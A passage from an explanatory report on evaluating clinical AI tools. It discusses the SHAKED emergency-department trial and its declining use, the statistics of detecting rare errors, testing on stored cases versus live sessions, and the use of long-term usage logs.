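Other studies give reason to treat clinicians' satisfaction with caution. In *Real-world human-LLM interactions*, physicians rated answers to their own clinical questions, and their satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature cited in the answers. Ratings are more informative when they compare alternatives and the raters don't know which is which. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a blinded comparison, one-line summaries by a language model scored higher than those by physicians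 for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. This is good evidence about the text, but the researchers still call for a test in a working emergency department before any hospital adopts the summaries.

### Advice that doctors stopped opening

Doctors may stop using a tool even when its advice is good. SHAKED is a decision-support system for emergency departments, built on several language models. A four-week trial published in *Nature Medicine* followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate and that the researchers detected no harm to patients. But clinicians' use of the system fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study.

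Each extra hour on shift reduced the odds that a doctor would open the software by 28 percent. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. At that rate, a doctor with a 60 percent chance of opening the software at the start of a shift would have about a 29 percent chance after four hours and a 10 percent chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the drop in use during a shift to fatigue. That is plausible, but the department may also have become busier as the shift went on, which would reduce use even among doctors who weren't tired. Fatigue within a shift can't easily explain the decline over four weeks, since every week has early and late hours. Novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned when the system was worth opening. Their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Some of the decline may therefore reflect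 doctors sensibly choosing when to use the system, and only interviews with them could show how much.

The trial found no clear benefit for the department. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with the system, a difference that could be due to chance. The American Technion Society's *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* reports the developers' more favorable account of routine use at Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, where they say that in six months the system cut the time to admit a patient by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. The trial's figures deserve more weight because it had a comparison unit running at the same time.

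A live session could hardly have predicted the decline in use, because the participant has agreed to use the tool, an observer is waiting, and the session ends within the hour. At most, the team could have counted the steps needed to open the software and asked which ones a doctor would skip on a difficult night.

An early study in rural Kenya suggests that a tool does not need high accuracy to keep its users. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* reports that staff in four newborn units used an assistant called AIFYA for 550 babies, and that 92 percent of users found it useful. Independent experts judged 75 percent of its recommendations correct and another 15 percent partly correct, a weaker result than SHAKED's. The researchers attribute the high use to the program working offline and to coaching by people, but they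 had no comparison group without coaching, so this remains their interpretation.

### Errors too rare for a live session

Live sessions are a poor way to find rare errors. Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous reply, such as a dose ten times too high, once in 200 replies. If eight users each see one reply, the chance that the error appears at all is

1 − 0.995⁸ ≈ 0.04,

or 4 percent. If each user sees six different replies, the team has 48 chances and the figure rises to 21 percent. If everyone sees the same six saved replies, it falls to 3 percent. Eight sessions without an error prove little. Even if 6 percent of replies were wrong, 48 different replies would contain no error about one time in 20.

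A tester using stored cases needs 598 replies for a 95 percent chance of seeing, at least once, an error that occurs in 1 in 200 replies. With 2,000 replies, the tester would expect about ten errors and could estimate the true rate at between roughly 1 in 420 and 1 in 110. Once the team has recorded the error, it can show it to users in a session and see who catches it.

Detecting failures in one group of patients also takes many cases. Suppose an image reader finds 90 percent of 1,000 misplaced breathing tubes, but only 70 of the 100 in patients with a severely curved spine. Its sensitivity for everyone else is 92 percent, and 100 patients with curved spines are enough for the tester to be fairly sure that the gap is real. Eight sessions with six cases each would include about five of these patients, and one or two misses would look like bad luck. The tester also has to report the group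 separately, because the overall figure of 90 percent does not show the gap.

Many retrospective tests are also too small for this. The six correct answers in 13 complex hip cases are compatible with a true accuracy from about 23 to 71 percent. Only three of the 74 patients had a labral tear, an injury to the cartilage rim of the hip socket.

Users can still notice possible problems that a larger test is needed to confirm or rule out. One physician in San Diego noticed that a summary left out a severe premenstrual disorder for which the patient had changed medication, and asked whether the model might be biased against mentioning women's symptoms. A single summary can't answer that, but a tester could take several hundred records of men and women with comparable conditions and count the omissions in each group.

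Stored cases are also better suited than live sessions to comparing two models. A tester needs about 3,200 cases with the disease per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 90 and 92 percent sensitivity. Running both models on the same cases usually reduces that number, but it is still far more than any hospital could cover in live sessions. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (2025) compared several models on stored records from an intensive-care database. Such a test is also easy to repeat, which matters when a company replaces the model behind its product. A hospital could rerun thousands of cases overnight, whereas recruiting eight more clinicians could take weeks.

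Results on stored cases do not always carry over to new patients. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found that only eight of 20 studies had tested AI in live or prospective settings. In the tests that covered several sites, the tools performed worse than they had in retrospective tests, though some still reduced deaths among high-risk patients. Accuracy testing therefore needs to continue after a hospital introduces a tool. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this for Google's eye-screening system by examining about 1 percent of the photographs from its routine use at an Indian eye hospital.

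### One session or several weeks

A single session is enough to find problems that arise whenever someone uses the tool as intended. All four Copenhagen students with the AI lacked directions for moving the probe, and pathologists commonly struggled with entries that changed back after they typed them. Finding problems that depend on the room or the equipment takes at least one visit to the place where staff will work. A nurse in a bright laboratory with a fast connection would have had few photographs refused.

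Other problems develop only through repetition, or involve people who are not in the session. For the breathing-tube reader, a team might plan as follows:

| Possible problem | Where the team would find it |
|---|---|
| Doctors take the target box for the tip of the tube | One session |
| The reader refuses X-rays from the ward's portable machine | A visit to the ward, or a session with X-rays taken there |
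| Staff stop opening the result at night | Usage logs over several weeks |
| Doctors stop checking the tube themselves | Repeated tests over months, including cases the reader gets wrong |
| The reader misses one misplaced tube in 200 | An accuracy test on hundreds of misplaced tubes |

Longer use can also correct the impressions left by a single session. In a pilot that TechTarget describes, 11 physicians at a Stanford hospital unit spent ten weeks with a system that drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays each night. Stanford (2026) reports that they felt significantly less burned out, but that they saved only modest time compared with the effort they thought they had been spared. After one session, physicians could have reported only their impression. The relief may still be real, since correcting a draft can be less tiring than writing one even if it takes nearly as long.

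Problems can also disappear over weeks of use, as almost half of the Danish nurses' initial problems did. To follow changes in either direction, a team needs both usage logs and conversations with users. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) used both in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, a study of a language-model assistant in private clinics in Kenya. They analyzed the software's records of every consultation over eight months and collected the views of 42 staff, including clinical officers, nurses and managers. A team can use the logs to find the week, hour and clinic in which use declined, then ask staff what was happening at the time. The team should decide what to log before live use begins, because it cannot recover unlogged data from the early weeks later.
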